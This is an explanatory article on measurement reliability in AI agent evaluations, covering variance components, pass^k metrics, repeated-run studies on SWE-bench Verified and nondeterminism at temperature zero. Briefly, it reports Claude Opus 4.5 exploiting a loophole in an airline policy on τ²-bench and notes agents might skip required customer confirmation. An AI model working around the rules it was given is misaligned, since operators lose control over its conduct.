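# Sources of variance and test-retest reliability in evaluating AI agents

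## What reliability means when an AI agent is tested

An AI agent is a language model combined with a scaffold, the software that manages the model's memory, gives it tools and turns its output into actions. Developers test agents by setting them tasks and counting how many they complete. The count often changes when they repeat the test, even if the agent and the tasks stay the same. For example, an agent that completes 61 of 100 tasks on Monday may complete 57 on Tuesday. Reliability is the extent to which scores agree across such repeats. Psychologists, starting with Charles Spearman in 1904, developed the basic theory for examinations and aptitude tests, and people who evaluate AI now borrow from it.

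### One evaluation, step by step

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents as customer-service staff for an invented shop. The shop has a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, a written policy, and 15 tools for reading or changing the records. In one of the 115 shop tasks, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent must work out which saves her more. A second language model plays Davis from a short brief. When the conversation ends, a program checks that the shop's database matches the one correct final state and that the agent told Davis the two amounts she asked about. The agent scores 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise.

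Davis's task is a probe, meaning one test item. Its wording is the way it is phrased, a run is one complete attempt from a fresh start, and the judge is whatever turns the finished run into a score. Each of these could have been different. Yao and colleagues could have written 115 other retail tasks of the same kind, and a given agent might have done better on those; this is task noise. The customer could have made the same request in other words. Runs of the same task can also differ, because a language model usually picks each next word by a weighted random draw. An agent may open with a question in one run and a database search in the next, and a small early difference can change the rest of the conversation. The simulated customer draws its words at random too, so two runs of Davis's task differ on both sides of the conversation.

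An agent's score also depends on the computing resources it is given. Engineers at Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on technical computing tasks, under several resource allowances. Scores under the largest and smallest allowances differed by 6 percentage points.

τ-bench grades each finished run with a fixed program, which gives the same run the same score every time. Evaluators of tone or research summaries can rarely use such a program, so they give a language model a set of grading criteria. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that vague criteria produce inconsistent judgments.

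Carelessly written test tasks can make an agent look erratic. If Davis's brief left out her preferred payment method, the simulated customer might name different cards in different runs, and an agent that did everything right could end up with the wrong database. Yao and colleagues therefore rewrote their briefs after trial runs, ran each retail task more than 40 times, and inspected every task with a success rate at or near zero.

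### Observed score, true score and error

The classical model of a test score is short:

X = T + E

X is the observed score, T the true score and E the error. As Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, explain, the true score is the average that a test-taker would obtain over endless repeats of the measurement. Nobody can observe it, and it need not equal the quality that the test designer hoped to capture. Error is the distance between one observed score and that average, so over many repeats it comes to zero. If true scores and errors are uncorrelated, their variances add up, and the reliability coefficient is the share of the total that comes from true differences:

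reliability = variance of T / variance of X

A coefficient of 1 means that all the differences between observed scores are real. A coefficient of 0 means that they are all noise.

The true score is an average over repeats, so someone has to decide what counts as a repeat, and Lee and Harris argue that no choice is right for every purpose. For example, a lenient judge's leniency is part of every true score if the evaluator reruns the agents with that same judge each time, but it counts as error if each repeat uses a new judge.

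A coefficient has no units, so evaluators often want an error bar as well. The standard error of measurement supplies one:

standard error = (standard deviation of X) × √(1 − reliability)

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, gives the example of a benchmark with a reliability of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 5 points across models' scores. The standard error is about 1.58 points, so a 95% interval extends roughly 3.2 points either side of a model's score. On a crowded leaderboard, many other models' scores would fall within that interval.

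The same example shows why a reliability coefficient means little unless we know which group was tested. The total variance is 25, of which 22.5 is true variance and 2.5 is error, so the reliability is 0.90. If only a few leading models take the benchmark, and their true scores have a variance of 2.5, the error variance stays the same but the reliability falls to 2.5 / 5, or 0.50. *We need to talk about reliability* makes the general point that even an extremely accurate measure cannot tell apart individuals whose scores are almost identical.

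If each run of a probe is scored as pass or fail, and an agent passes with probability p, the variance between runs is p(1 − p). This variance is highest when p is 0.5, where it equals 0.25. It falls to 0.09 when p is 0.9, and to zero when the agent always passes or always fails.

### Retests, parallel forms and raters

Psychologists have long distinguished several kinds of reliability according to what they repeat. Each has a counterpart in agent testing.

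| Kind | What psychologists repeat | Counterpart for an agent | Variation it picks up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-retest | The same test, at a later time | New runs of the same probes in the same wording | Run noise, and anything that changed in between |
| Parallel-form | A second form built to the same specification | The same probes reworded, or new probes of the same kind | Effects of wording; task noise if the probes are new |
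| Inter-rater | Marking of the same scripts by another person | Scoring of the same finished runs by another judge | Judge choice variance |
| Intra-rater | Marking of the same scripts by the same person | Scoring of the same finished runs by the same judge again | Judge repeat noise |

These coefficients measure different things. High agreement between two judges is no evidence that a second run would have given a similar result, because both judges looked at the same run. The usual statistic for repeated runs is the intraclass correlation, and the section on the GAIA and FRAMES benchmarks gives estimates of it from data.

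Retesting an agent differs from retesting a person, partly in the agent's favour. Lee and Harris note that memory may bias a human retest, since people recall their earlier answers. An agent that starts afresh recalls nothing, provided that the scaffold has kept no notes and the evaluator has reset the environment. But a retest also assumes that the true score has not changed, and this assumption can be less safe for agents than for people, because the company hosting the model may have changed it between tests.

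An evaluator could change the runs, the wordings and the judge all at once, then correlate the new scores with the old ones. Lee and Harris describe a version of this for testing people, in which both the test form and the occasion change, and many investigators prefer it because they want conclusions that hold across both. If the correlation were low, the evaluator would know that something was unstable, but not whether it was the runs, the wordings or the judge.

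### Objects, facets and variance components

Generalizability theory splits the single error term into parts. *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (Cronbach, Gleser and colleagues, 1972) sets out the theory in full, and Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (2001) is a standard later treatment. The object of measurement is the thing whose differences count as signal, such as a person, a model or an agent. A facet is a condition of measurement that could have been different, such as the probe, the judge or the run. A variance component is the part of the total variance that comes from one source, which can be a facet or a combination of facets.

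Brennan's teaching module of 1992, also called *Generalizability Theory*, works through an invented writing test in which every person answers every essay prompt and every rater marks every essay. For agent testing one can read "agent" for person, "probe" for prompt and "judge" for rater. The variance components for a single mark are:

| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Persons | 0.25 |
| Prompts | 0.06 |
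| Raters | 0.02 |
| Persons × prompts | 0.15 |
| Persons × raters | 0.04 |
| Prompts × raters | 0.00 |
| Everything else | 0.12 |

The figures for prompts and raters alone are main effects, which reflect that some prompts are harder for everybody and some raters are stricter with everybody. The rows with a multiplication sign are interactions. The 0.15 means that different candidates do well on different prompts, so their ranking depends on which prompt they get.

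When the purpose is to rank people, the main effects of prompt and rater don't matter, because a hard prompt or a strict rater lowers every score equally. Only the error terms that involve persons can change their order, and these sum to 0.15 + 0.04 + 0.12 = 0.31. The generalizability coefficient for a ranking based on one prompt and one rater is therefore 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.31), or about 0.45. When the purpose is to decide whether a person meets a fixed standard, the main effects also count as error. The error variance rises to 0.39, and the corresponding coefficient is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.39), or about 0.39. Averaging over three prompts and two raters raises the coefficient for ranking to 0.74. This kind of projection is called a decision study, and the section on the AILuminate study examines one in detail.

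Main effects cancel in this way only when all the agents face the same conditions. If one developer reports results on an easier selection of tasks, the difference between the agents' scores will include the difference in task difficulty.

Evaluators also choose what counts as the object of measurement. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, consider a model that does well in one scaffold and badly in another. This variance is signal for a company choosing a complete system to deploy, because the fit between model and scaffold is part of what it is buying, but it is error for a researcher who wants to rank the underlying models. They conclude that reliability is not a property of a benchmark alone. A claim of reliability has to specify the object, the range of conditions over which the result should hold, and the design of the test.

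### Isolating one source

The leftover variance, listed as "everything else" (0.12 in Brennan's table), is hard to interpret, and agent evaluations have a lot of it. If each agent attempts each probe only once, a score of 0 may mean that the agent has a particular weakness on that probe, or that it was unlucky. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that no statistical method can separate the two without several runs of the same agent on the same probe.

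To isolate one source of variance, an evaluator holds every earlier step fixed and repeats only the step where that source enters. This follows from Lee and Harris's principle that only the conditions that count as error should vary between repeats. Having the same judge score a saved run again measures judge repeat noise, and having other judges score that run measures judge choice variance. Restarting the agent with the same probe and wording measures run noise. Rephrasing the same probe measures the effect of wording.

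Repeating a step also repeats every step after it. New runs need new judgments, so the spread of scores across new runs includes the judge's noise as well as the agent's. Evaluators can separate these sources by measuring the noise in the last step first and working backwards. Suppose that, on a scale of 0 to 100, rescoring one saved run gives scores with a variance of 4, and scoring fresh runs once each gives a variance of 13. If the two sources are independent, run noise accounts for the remaining 9. Without the rescoring, an evaluator would have attributed all 13 to the agent.

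Wordings need the same care. With K runs for each wording, the variance between the wordings' average scores is approximately

(variance due to wording) + (variance between runs) / K

If an evaluator runs the agent only once per wording, the measured variation between wordings includes all of the run-to-run noise, and the evaluator may mistake chance differences for sensitivity to phrasing.

Some steps in a test are hard to hold fixed. In τ-bench, the agent never sees the written brief. A simulated customer conveys it in its own words, so the wording varies slightly with every run. Scripting the customer's lines in advance would fix the wording, but the customer could then no longer respond to what the agent does. Repeated runs of τ-bench therefore measure the joint variation of the agent and the simulated customer.

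### Consistent and wrong

A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is reliable but wrong, and repeating the reading will not reveal the error. Reliability therefore does not show whether a test is valid, that is, whether it measures what it is supposed to measure.

The program that judges τ-bench can consistently give the wrong score. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might issue a return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation, which the shop's policy requires, and still leave the database in the correct final state. The program would give that run full marks on every rescoring. The opposite mistake also occurs. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking problem in the successor test, τ²-bench, as written, because it found a loophole in the airline's policy and reached a better solution for the customer.

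Consistent bias can even raise a reliability coefficient. Lee and Harris observe that if bias differs between test-takers and enters the calculation at all, it belongs with the true-score variance. For example, if a language-model judge gives higher scores to long answers, wordy agents get extra points on every repeat. This can widen the gaps between agents and make the test look more reliable than it would under a fair judge. Adding a second judge with the same bias doesn't reveal the problem, because the two judges agree. Changing the test design sometimes does. If a judge compares two answers and favours whichever comes first, its verdict will change when the evaluator swaps the order.

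A test must be reliable to be valid, because scores that are mostly noise cannot measure any property of the agent well, however carefully the tasks were designed.

### Reliable evaluations and reliable agents

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "reliability" in a second sense, as a property of the agent, and divides it into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. One of its measures, outcome consistency, is calculated for each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on that task. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64.

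For a customer who needs an agent to behave consistently, the variation between runs is the finding. For someone who wants to know the agent's average success rate, the same variation is error to be averaged out. An evaluation can therefore be reliable even when the agent is not. If an agent succeeds at a probe exactly half the time, 400 runs measure its success rate with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The evaluation is then fairly reliable, although the result of any single run is as unpredictable as a coin flip. More runs would improve the estimate but would not make the agent more consistent for the customer. Conversely, an agent might do exactly the same thing every time and still get different scores because the judge is inconsistent.

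Researchers define the reliability of agents in different ways. Rabanser and colleagues want a measure that does not depend on capability, so under their formula an agent that fails a task every time has a perfect outcome consistency of 1. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) instead defines reliability as reproducible success, and by that definition the same agent has none. Each definition is defensible, but readers need to know which is in use when they see a claim that one agent is "more reliable" than another.

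### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Three measures summarise repeated runs that pass or fail. Pass@1 is the chance that a single run succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, which researchers on code generation adopted because a programmer with good automatic checks can discard the failures. Pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", is the chance that all k runs succeed. Yao and colleagues proposed it for work like customer service, where each customer gets one attempt and expects it to go right. All three are averages over probes.

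Suppose an agent makes three runs at each of four probes.

| Probe | Successes in 3 runs | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The same twelve runs give 50%, 75% or 25%, depending on the measure. When a probe has more than k runs, Yao and colleagues count combinations. If c of a probe's n runs succeed, pass^k is the number of ways to choose k successful runs divided by the number of ways to choose any k runs, and pass@k is one minus the same ratio calculated for failed runs. Averaged over the four probes above, pass^2 is 33% and pass@2 is 67%.

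For a single probe with independent runs, pass^k is the success rate raised to the power k. Anthropic illustrates this with an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, for which the chance of three successes in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. Applying the formula to the average of the four probes would give 0.5³, or 12.5%, which is half the figure in the table, because the average hides the fact that the agent always succeeded at A and never at D. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general result that when runs share a hidden condition that affects their chances of success, pass^k is at least as high as the average success rate to the power k, and a large gap is a reason to examine the data before treating the runs as independent. The difficulty of the probe is one such condition. A server that slows down during one batch of runs would be another, more worrying one.

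GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, completed about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks in a single run, but its pass^8, the chance of completing a task in all eight of eight runs, was about 25%. If every task had the same 61% chance of success and the runs were independent, pass^8 would be only 2%. So the model must have completed a sizeable group of tasks almost every time and failed mostly on the others.

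With three runs, an estimate of pass^3 for one probe can only be 0 or 1, and an agent that succeeds nine times in ten will still fail at least one of the three about a quarter of the time. Pass@1 also needs repeated runs, because a single run per probe estimates the same quantity as ten runs but with ten times the variance from run noise. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that many studies report only pass@1, too often from a single run, and seldom state how many runs they used.

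## Ten identical runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks. In each task, an agent receives the code of a real project and a request, filed on GitHub, to fix a bug or add a feature. Automated tests then check whether the agent's changes meet the request. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarni Bjarnason, André Silva and Martin Monperrus, uses these tasks to measure how much an agent's score varies across repeated runs of the same evaluation.

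They chose three open-weight models, which anyone can download. Qwen3-32B is a mid-sized general model, DeepSWE-preview is a version of it with extra training in programming, and Devstral-2 is a larger programming model from the French company Mistral. Each model ran in two scaffolds. Nano-agent is a minimal one the researchers wrote themselves, and R2E-Gym is a richer one that DeepSWE-preview's developers had used to train it. Each pairing ran at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. One was the setting the model's developers recommend, and the other was 0, which in theory removes the randomness.

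One sweep is a single run at each of the 500 tasks and yields one benchmark score. Each of the twelve combinations went through ten sweeps, for a total of 60,000 runs with about 31 tool calls per run. The tasks, their wording and their tests stayed the same, so the differences between a combination's ten scores are run noise, unless some tests gave inconsistent results. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved, with the standard deviation between sweeps in brackets.

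| Model | Temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 16.4 (0.7) | 23.9 (1.4) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 16.4 (1.2) | 22.3 (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 31.4 (1.0) | 34.4 (1.5) |
| DeepSWE-preview | 0 | 20.4 (1.0) | 19.2 (1.5) |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 63.5 (1.1) | 34.9 (1.5) |
| Devstral-2 | 0 | 63.8 (1.6) | 35.4 (1.7) |

Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten sweeps differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For example, Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym at temperature 0.6 solved 21.4% of the tasks in its worst sweep and 26.4% in its best. A developer who got the first score before changing the agent and the second afterwards would see a 5-point gain even if the change had no effect.

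That would take bad luck, since the range over ten sweeps is the gap between the highest and lowest scores. But smaller false gains are common. The median standard deviation in the study was 1.5 points. If scores follow a normal distribution with that spread, two sweeps of the same agent differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time and by 3 points or more about one time in six, and developers do announce improvements of this size.

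### Tasks that go either way

At its recommended temperature, DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%. Over five runs, it solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once (pass@5) and 15.5% every time (pass^5). Devstral-2 in nano-agent had a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

The share of tasks with mixed results over five runs, pass@5 minus pass^5, is 37% for DeepSWE-preview and 27% for Devstral-2. All the run noise comes from tasks like these. If DeepSWE-preview had the same 34.4% chance of solving each task, the standard deviation between sweeps would be √(0.344 × 0.656 / 500), or 2.1 points, but the measured value was 1.5.

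Retries helped Devstral-2 most in R2E-Gym at temperature 0. Its pass@5 was about 60%, which is 24.9 points above its pass@1 of 35.4% and close to the same model's single-run score in nano-agent. R2E-Gym seems to have made Devstral-2 much less reliable while making few tasks impossible for it. An evaluator who ran each task once would have seen only the low score.

### Why temperature 0 does not remove the noise

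A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A lower temperature makes the random choice of each token more likely to be the most probable one. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same input should always give the same output.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the variation between runs in the KTH experiment. The standard deviations ran from 1.0 to 1.8 points, which was higher than at the recommended temperature in four of the six pairings of model and scaffold and no lower in the other two. Ten sweeps measure a standard deviation poorly (the true value could plausibly be anything from 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate), so this is weak evidence that temperature 0 adds noise, but it is good evidence that temperature 0 does not make an agent repeatable. The setting can also change how well an agent performs. It lowered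 DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in nano-agent and 15 in R2E-Gym.

The explanation begins with how computers round numbers. They store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

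Such errors are usually too small to matter, but they can change which token is most probable when two are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two answers by one model to the same question at the point where they diverged. In one computation, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had a probability of 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

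Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 on twelve set-ups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. One small reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 points across the set-ups with BF16, a common 16-bit number format, and zero with 32-bit numbers. The 9 points are partly due to the test being short, since AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and each is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.0 point with BF16 and 0.1 with 32-bit numbers.

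A change of hardware cannot explain why two runs on the same machine differ. Yuan and colleagues suggested that a processor's many parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order, which changes the order of the additions. Thinking Machines disputes this, because its researchers repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result each time. They attribute the differences to batching, in which a server handles several users' requests together. The server's software changes the order of additions depending on how many requests are in the batch. That number depends on how busy the server is, which an individual user cannot see or control.

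They tested this by asking a Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth, and then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the researchers substituted routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, which shows that changes in the order of addition caused the differences in that set-up. The substitute routines are slower. In a separate speed test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with them.

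Agents also vary because they act on things outside the model. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) list sources of variation such as live databases, changing web pages, retries and timeouts, and point out that fixing the random seed controls only how tokens are sampled. (The section on testing on another machine or another day covers timeouts and hardware limits.) The KTH researchers ran the two smaller models on their own processors and used Devstral-2 through Mistral's servers. They did not repeat the experiment with batch-independent routines, so nobody knows how much of their temperature-0 noise came from arithmetic and how much from the tools.

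### How two runs part

Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so one difference can lead to more. The KTH researchers compared pairs of runs on the same task to find the first token that differed. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position was token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B in the same scaffold, it was token 9 at temperature 0.6 and token 32 at temperature 0. Temperature 0 delayed the first difference, but it still came within the first 1% of the run.

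One task asks the agent to add a method to Paginator, a class in the web framework Django that divides long lists into pages. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, the first run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the second with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched inside a single file, inserted the new method in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

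The example shows that a trivial difference in phrasing can precede opposite results, but not that early splits usually affect the outcome. Nearly all pairs of runs split early, yet Devstral-2 in nano-agent got the same result in all five runs on about 73% of the tasks. Two runs stop being identical at the first differing token, which may come long before anything that affects the outcome.

Comparing an agent's actions across runs helps explain why its results vary. Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) did this in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* for a deployed agent that answers questions about product documentation. The agent decides what to search for, how many searches to send at once and when to stop. They asked it 739 questions ten times each, with the model and settings fixed. The agent retrieved the correct documentation page in 61.5% of runs. It retrieved that page at least once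 for 69.4% of the questions, but in all ten runs for only 50.9%.

A language model then compared the answers to each question in pairs and judged that 8,092 pairs, about a quarter of the total, differed in substance. Gupta and colleagues looked for the first step at which the two runs of each such pair had acted differently:

| First difference between the runs | Share of differing pairs |
|---|---|
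| Searches: their number, type or content | 43.9% |
| Final text only | 18.0% |
| Reasoning before or after a search | 17.0% |
| Extra rounds of searching in one run | 12.2% |
| Choice of tools or document collections | 5.9% |
| Other | 3.0% |

The number of searches sent in the first round accounted for 20.1% of the differing pairs by itself. A developer could try to hold that number constant for each question, although Gupta and colleagues have not tested whether this would make the answers more consistent. It would not help with the 185 pairs in which the runs followed the same steps but still contradicted each other on a fact. The exact shares are less certain than the hit rates because they depend on cut-offs for textual similarity that the researchers chose and did not vary.

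### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose an evaluator puts two agents through n sweeps each, and that the scores of both have a standard deviation of s between sweeps. The average of n sweeps has a variance of s²/n, so the difference between the two averages has a standard error of s√(2/n). Under the usual 5% significance test, the evaluator declares a difference when the measured gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap d were exactly that large, the measured gap would fall short half the time. To detect it in 80% of experiments, d has to be larger by another 0.84 standard errors:

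d = (1.96 + 0.84) × s√(2/n)

Solving for n gives the number of sweeps per agent:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² s² / d²

If s is 1.5 points and d is 1 point, n is 2 × 7.84 × 2.25, or 35.3, so the evaluator needs 36 sweeps. For a gap of 2 points, n is a quarter of that, or 8.8, so the evaluator needs 9. The KTH researchers calculated n for the lowest, median and highest standard deviations they had observed.

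| True gap between the agents | s = 0.7 | s = 1.5 | s = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Detecting small gaps takes many runs. Thirty-six sweeps of each of two agents over 500 tasks come to 36,000 runs. With one sweep each and s at 1.5, the smallest gap an evaluator can detect with 80% power is about 6 points. Even this assumes that the evaluator already knows s, which cannot be estimated from a single sweep. The formula also assumes roughly normal scores. Eleven of the twelve combinations passed a normality test, but with ten scores each, the test would detect only large departures. The formula also leaves out task noise, which cannot be measured by repeating the same tasks.

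A company evaluating agents on one job of its own cannot average over 500 tasks, so its results will be much noisier. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) tested agents on improving a program that predicts flight delays, with the predictions scored on a continuous scale. It ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. The standard deviation between runs of a typical pairing was 0.0107, more than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. Comparisons based on three runs each put the weaker pairing ahead 28% to 44% of the time. By the same kind of power calculation, a comparison would need 39 to 113 runs per agent. However, taking the best of three attempts, after discarding any that broke the task's rules on data, reliably produced a better program.

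### Newer models

The models in the KTH study are no longer among the strongest, and the benchmark is now less trusted. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped publishing SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, after an audit found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined. Such faults can hide noise as well as distort scores, since a task whose tests reject every solution scores zero on every run.

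Stronger models are still inconsistent. Vrdoljak and colleagues ran seven recent models five times on each of 100 new programming tasks, and on 80 of the tasks no model earned full credit in all five runs. But they had chosen the tasks for difficulty, so many of the 80 were probably tasks the models couldn't solve, rather than tasks they solved inconsistently.

In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models in five scaffolds on 100 everyday jobs, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting emails and saved web pages. Each model made three attempts per job at each of three levels of reasoning effort, for 53,100 runs in total.

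| | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, the top scorer | 62.5% | 75.1% | 48.8% |
| Average of all combinations | 44.4% | 61.2% | 28.2% |

GPT-6 Astra's single-attempt success rate on ShellBench is close to Devstral-2's on SWE-bench Verified. It looks no more consistent, since it succeeded three times in a row about as often as Devstral-2 succeeded five times in a row. The two tests are too different for a strict comparison. ShellBench fails an attempt that misses any one criterion, so a small omission can change the result. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right venue but only 152 passed, mostly because the others did not name all the files they had relied on.

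The noise in the overall scores is about what independent runs would produce. On average, the three attempts disagreed in 33% of cases (61.2% minus 28.2%). A case with one or two successes out of three has an estimated variance of 1/3, so the average variance is 0.11. A model in one scaffold makes 300 runs per round of attempts, so its score should have a standard deviation of √(0.11 / 300), or 1.9 points. Koc and colleagues observed a median standard deviation of 2.0 points.

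Some of this noise comes from the judge, a language model that graded 90 of the 100 tasks. When the researchers had it grade 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. The pass^3 figures therefore understate the agents' consistency, though Koc and colleagues did not measure by how much.

The top three models scored within 1.1 points of one another over 4,500 runs each, with GPT-6 Astra first at 62.5% and GPT-6.1 Sol third at 61.4%. If Sol's results vary as much as Astra's, the gap between them has a standard error of about 0.6 points from run-to-run noise alone, which leaves it just short of significance at the 5% level.

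## Comparing two agents on the same tasks

An agent that beats another on 500 tasks might lose to it on 500 others of the same kind. The sample sizes in the previous section do not allow for this task noise. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) measures task noise and run noise together (calling them data noise and prediction noise) and shows how far each can be reduced when two models answer the same questions.

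### Two terms that add up

Suppose an evaluator draws one task at random from a large pool and runs an agent on it once, for a score of 0 or 1. Let pᵢ be the agent's success rate on task i. By the law of total variance, the variance of the score is the sum of two terms:

Var(score) = Var(pᵢ) + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first term is task noise, the variance of success rates across tasks. The second is run noise, the variance between runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. In the earlier example of four probes, the success rates were 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. If those rates are exact, their variance is 0.139 and the average run variance is 0.111, for a total of 0.25. For pass/fail scores the total always equals p(1 − p), where p is the average success rate, so only the split between task noise and run noise remains to be measured. For one sweep of N independent tasks, the standard error of the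 average score is √(p(1 − p)/N).

A standard deviation over repeated runs contains only the second term, prediction noise. Wang gives the example of two models that answer 50 and 52 of 100 questions correctly. If each model gives the same answers every time, the standard deviation over repeated runs is zero, and the two-question lead looks certain. But 50% on a sample of 100 questions has a standard error of √(0.25/100), or 5 points, so another 100 questions could easily reverse the order. According to Wang, the confidence intervals in the paper that introduced Terminal-Bench are wrong for this reason, because they are based on prediction noise alone.

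Some current agents come close to giving the same result every time. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 tasks from OSWorld, a test of operating desktop software, five times each. It earned full credit in all five runs on 42 tasks, in four runs on two tasks, and in none on the other six. Its overall score therefore changes little from one run of the 50 tasks to the next, but 50 tasks is a small sample.

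### Splitting one agent's noise

DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold solved 34.4% of 500 tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between sweeps. Neither Wang nor *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* splits this agent's noise into its two parts, but the published figures are enough to do it:

total standard error = √(0.344 × 0.656 / 500) = 2.1 points

task noise = √(2.1² − 1.5²) = 1.5 points

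Each source contributes about half of the variance. Averaging ten sweeps would cut the run noise to 0.5 points and the total to 1.6, but no number of sweeps would bring the total below 1.5.

The split is approximate because ten sweeps give only a rough estimate of the run noise. Wang recommends calculating the variance between runs separately for each task and then averaging. In a simulation with five runs of 100 coin-flip questions, this estimate had about 1/500 the variance of one based on the five total scores. The formula also treats the 500 tasks as independent. If tasks from the same software project tend to be easy or hard together, the true task noise is larger than the formula gives. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test with many questions about each passage.

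Treating repeated runs of the same tasks as independent can overstate or understate the uncertainty in an agent's score. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small, less capable coding agent attempted 128 tasks four times each, in each of two sessions. It failed 83 of the tasks in all eight runs and solved 10 in all eight. Treating one session's 512 runs as independent gives a standard error of 1.75 points. The variation within tasks implies a smaller error, about 1.0 points, if the same tasks are repeated. For new tasks of the same kind, the error is larger, about 3.0 points, because four runs at one task carry less information than one run at each of four tasks.

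The same calculation for a single sweep by each of the three agents gives these standard errors, in percentage points:

| Agent and test | Tasks | Average score | Run noise | Task noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 34.4% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Small coding agent | 128 | 19.5% | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OSWorld | 50 | 87.2% | 1.3 | 4.5 |

Repeated runs help most when run noise is large. Miller had already applied the law of total variance to language-model tests. In one of Miller's examples, the questions' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so task variance is 1/12 and run variance is 1/6. Two runs per question reduce total variance by a third and four runs by half, but more runs can never reduce it by more than two-thirds.

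Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove run noise. If these are true/false questions with one-word answers, temperature 0 turns every success rate above one half into 1 and every rate below it into 0. The run noise disappears, but the task variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total stays the same, and repeated runs can no longer reduce it. Wang observed a similar shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Run noise was the larger part at temperature 0.8 and task noise was the larger part at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

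### Why pairing helps

Let A and B be two agents' scores on a randomly drawn task, with averages a and b. The variance of their difference is the average of ((A − a) − (B − b))². Multiplying out the square gives (A − a)² + (B − b)² − 2(A − a)(B − b), and averaging each part gives

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is the average of (A − a)(B − b). It is positive when the agents tend to succeed on the same tasks. If each agent gets its own random sample of tasks, the covariance is zero and the two variances add. If both get the same tasks, the difficulty common to both agents cancels out of the difference between their scores, as it did for the prompts in Brennan's writing test.

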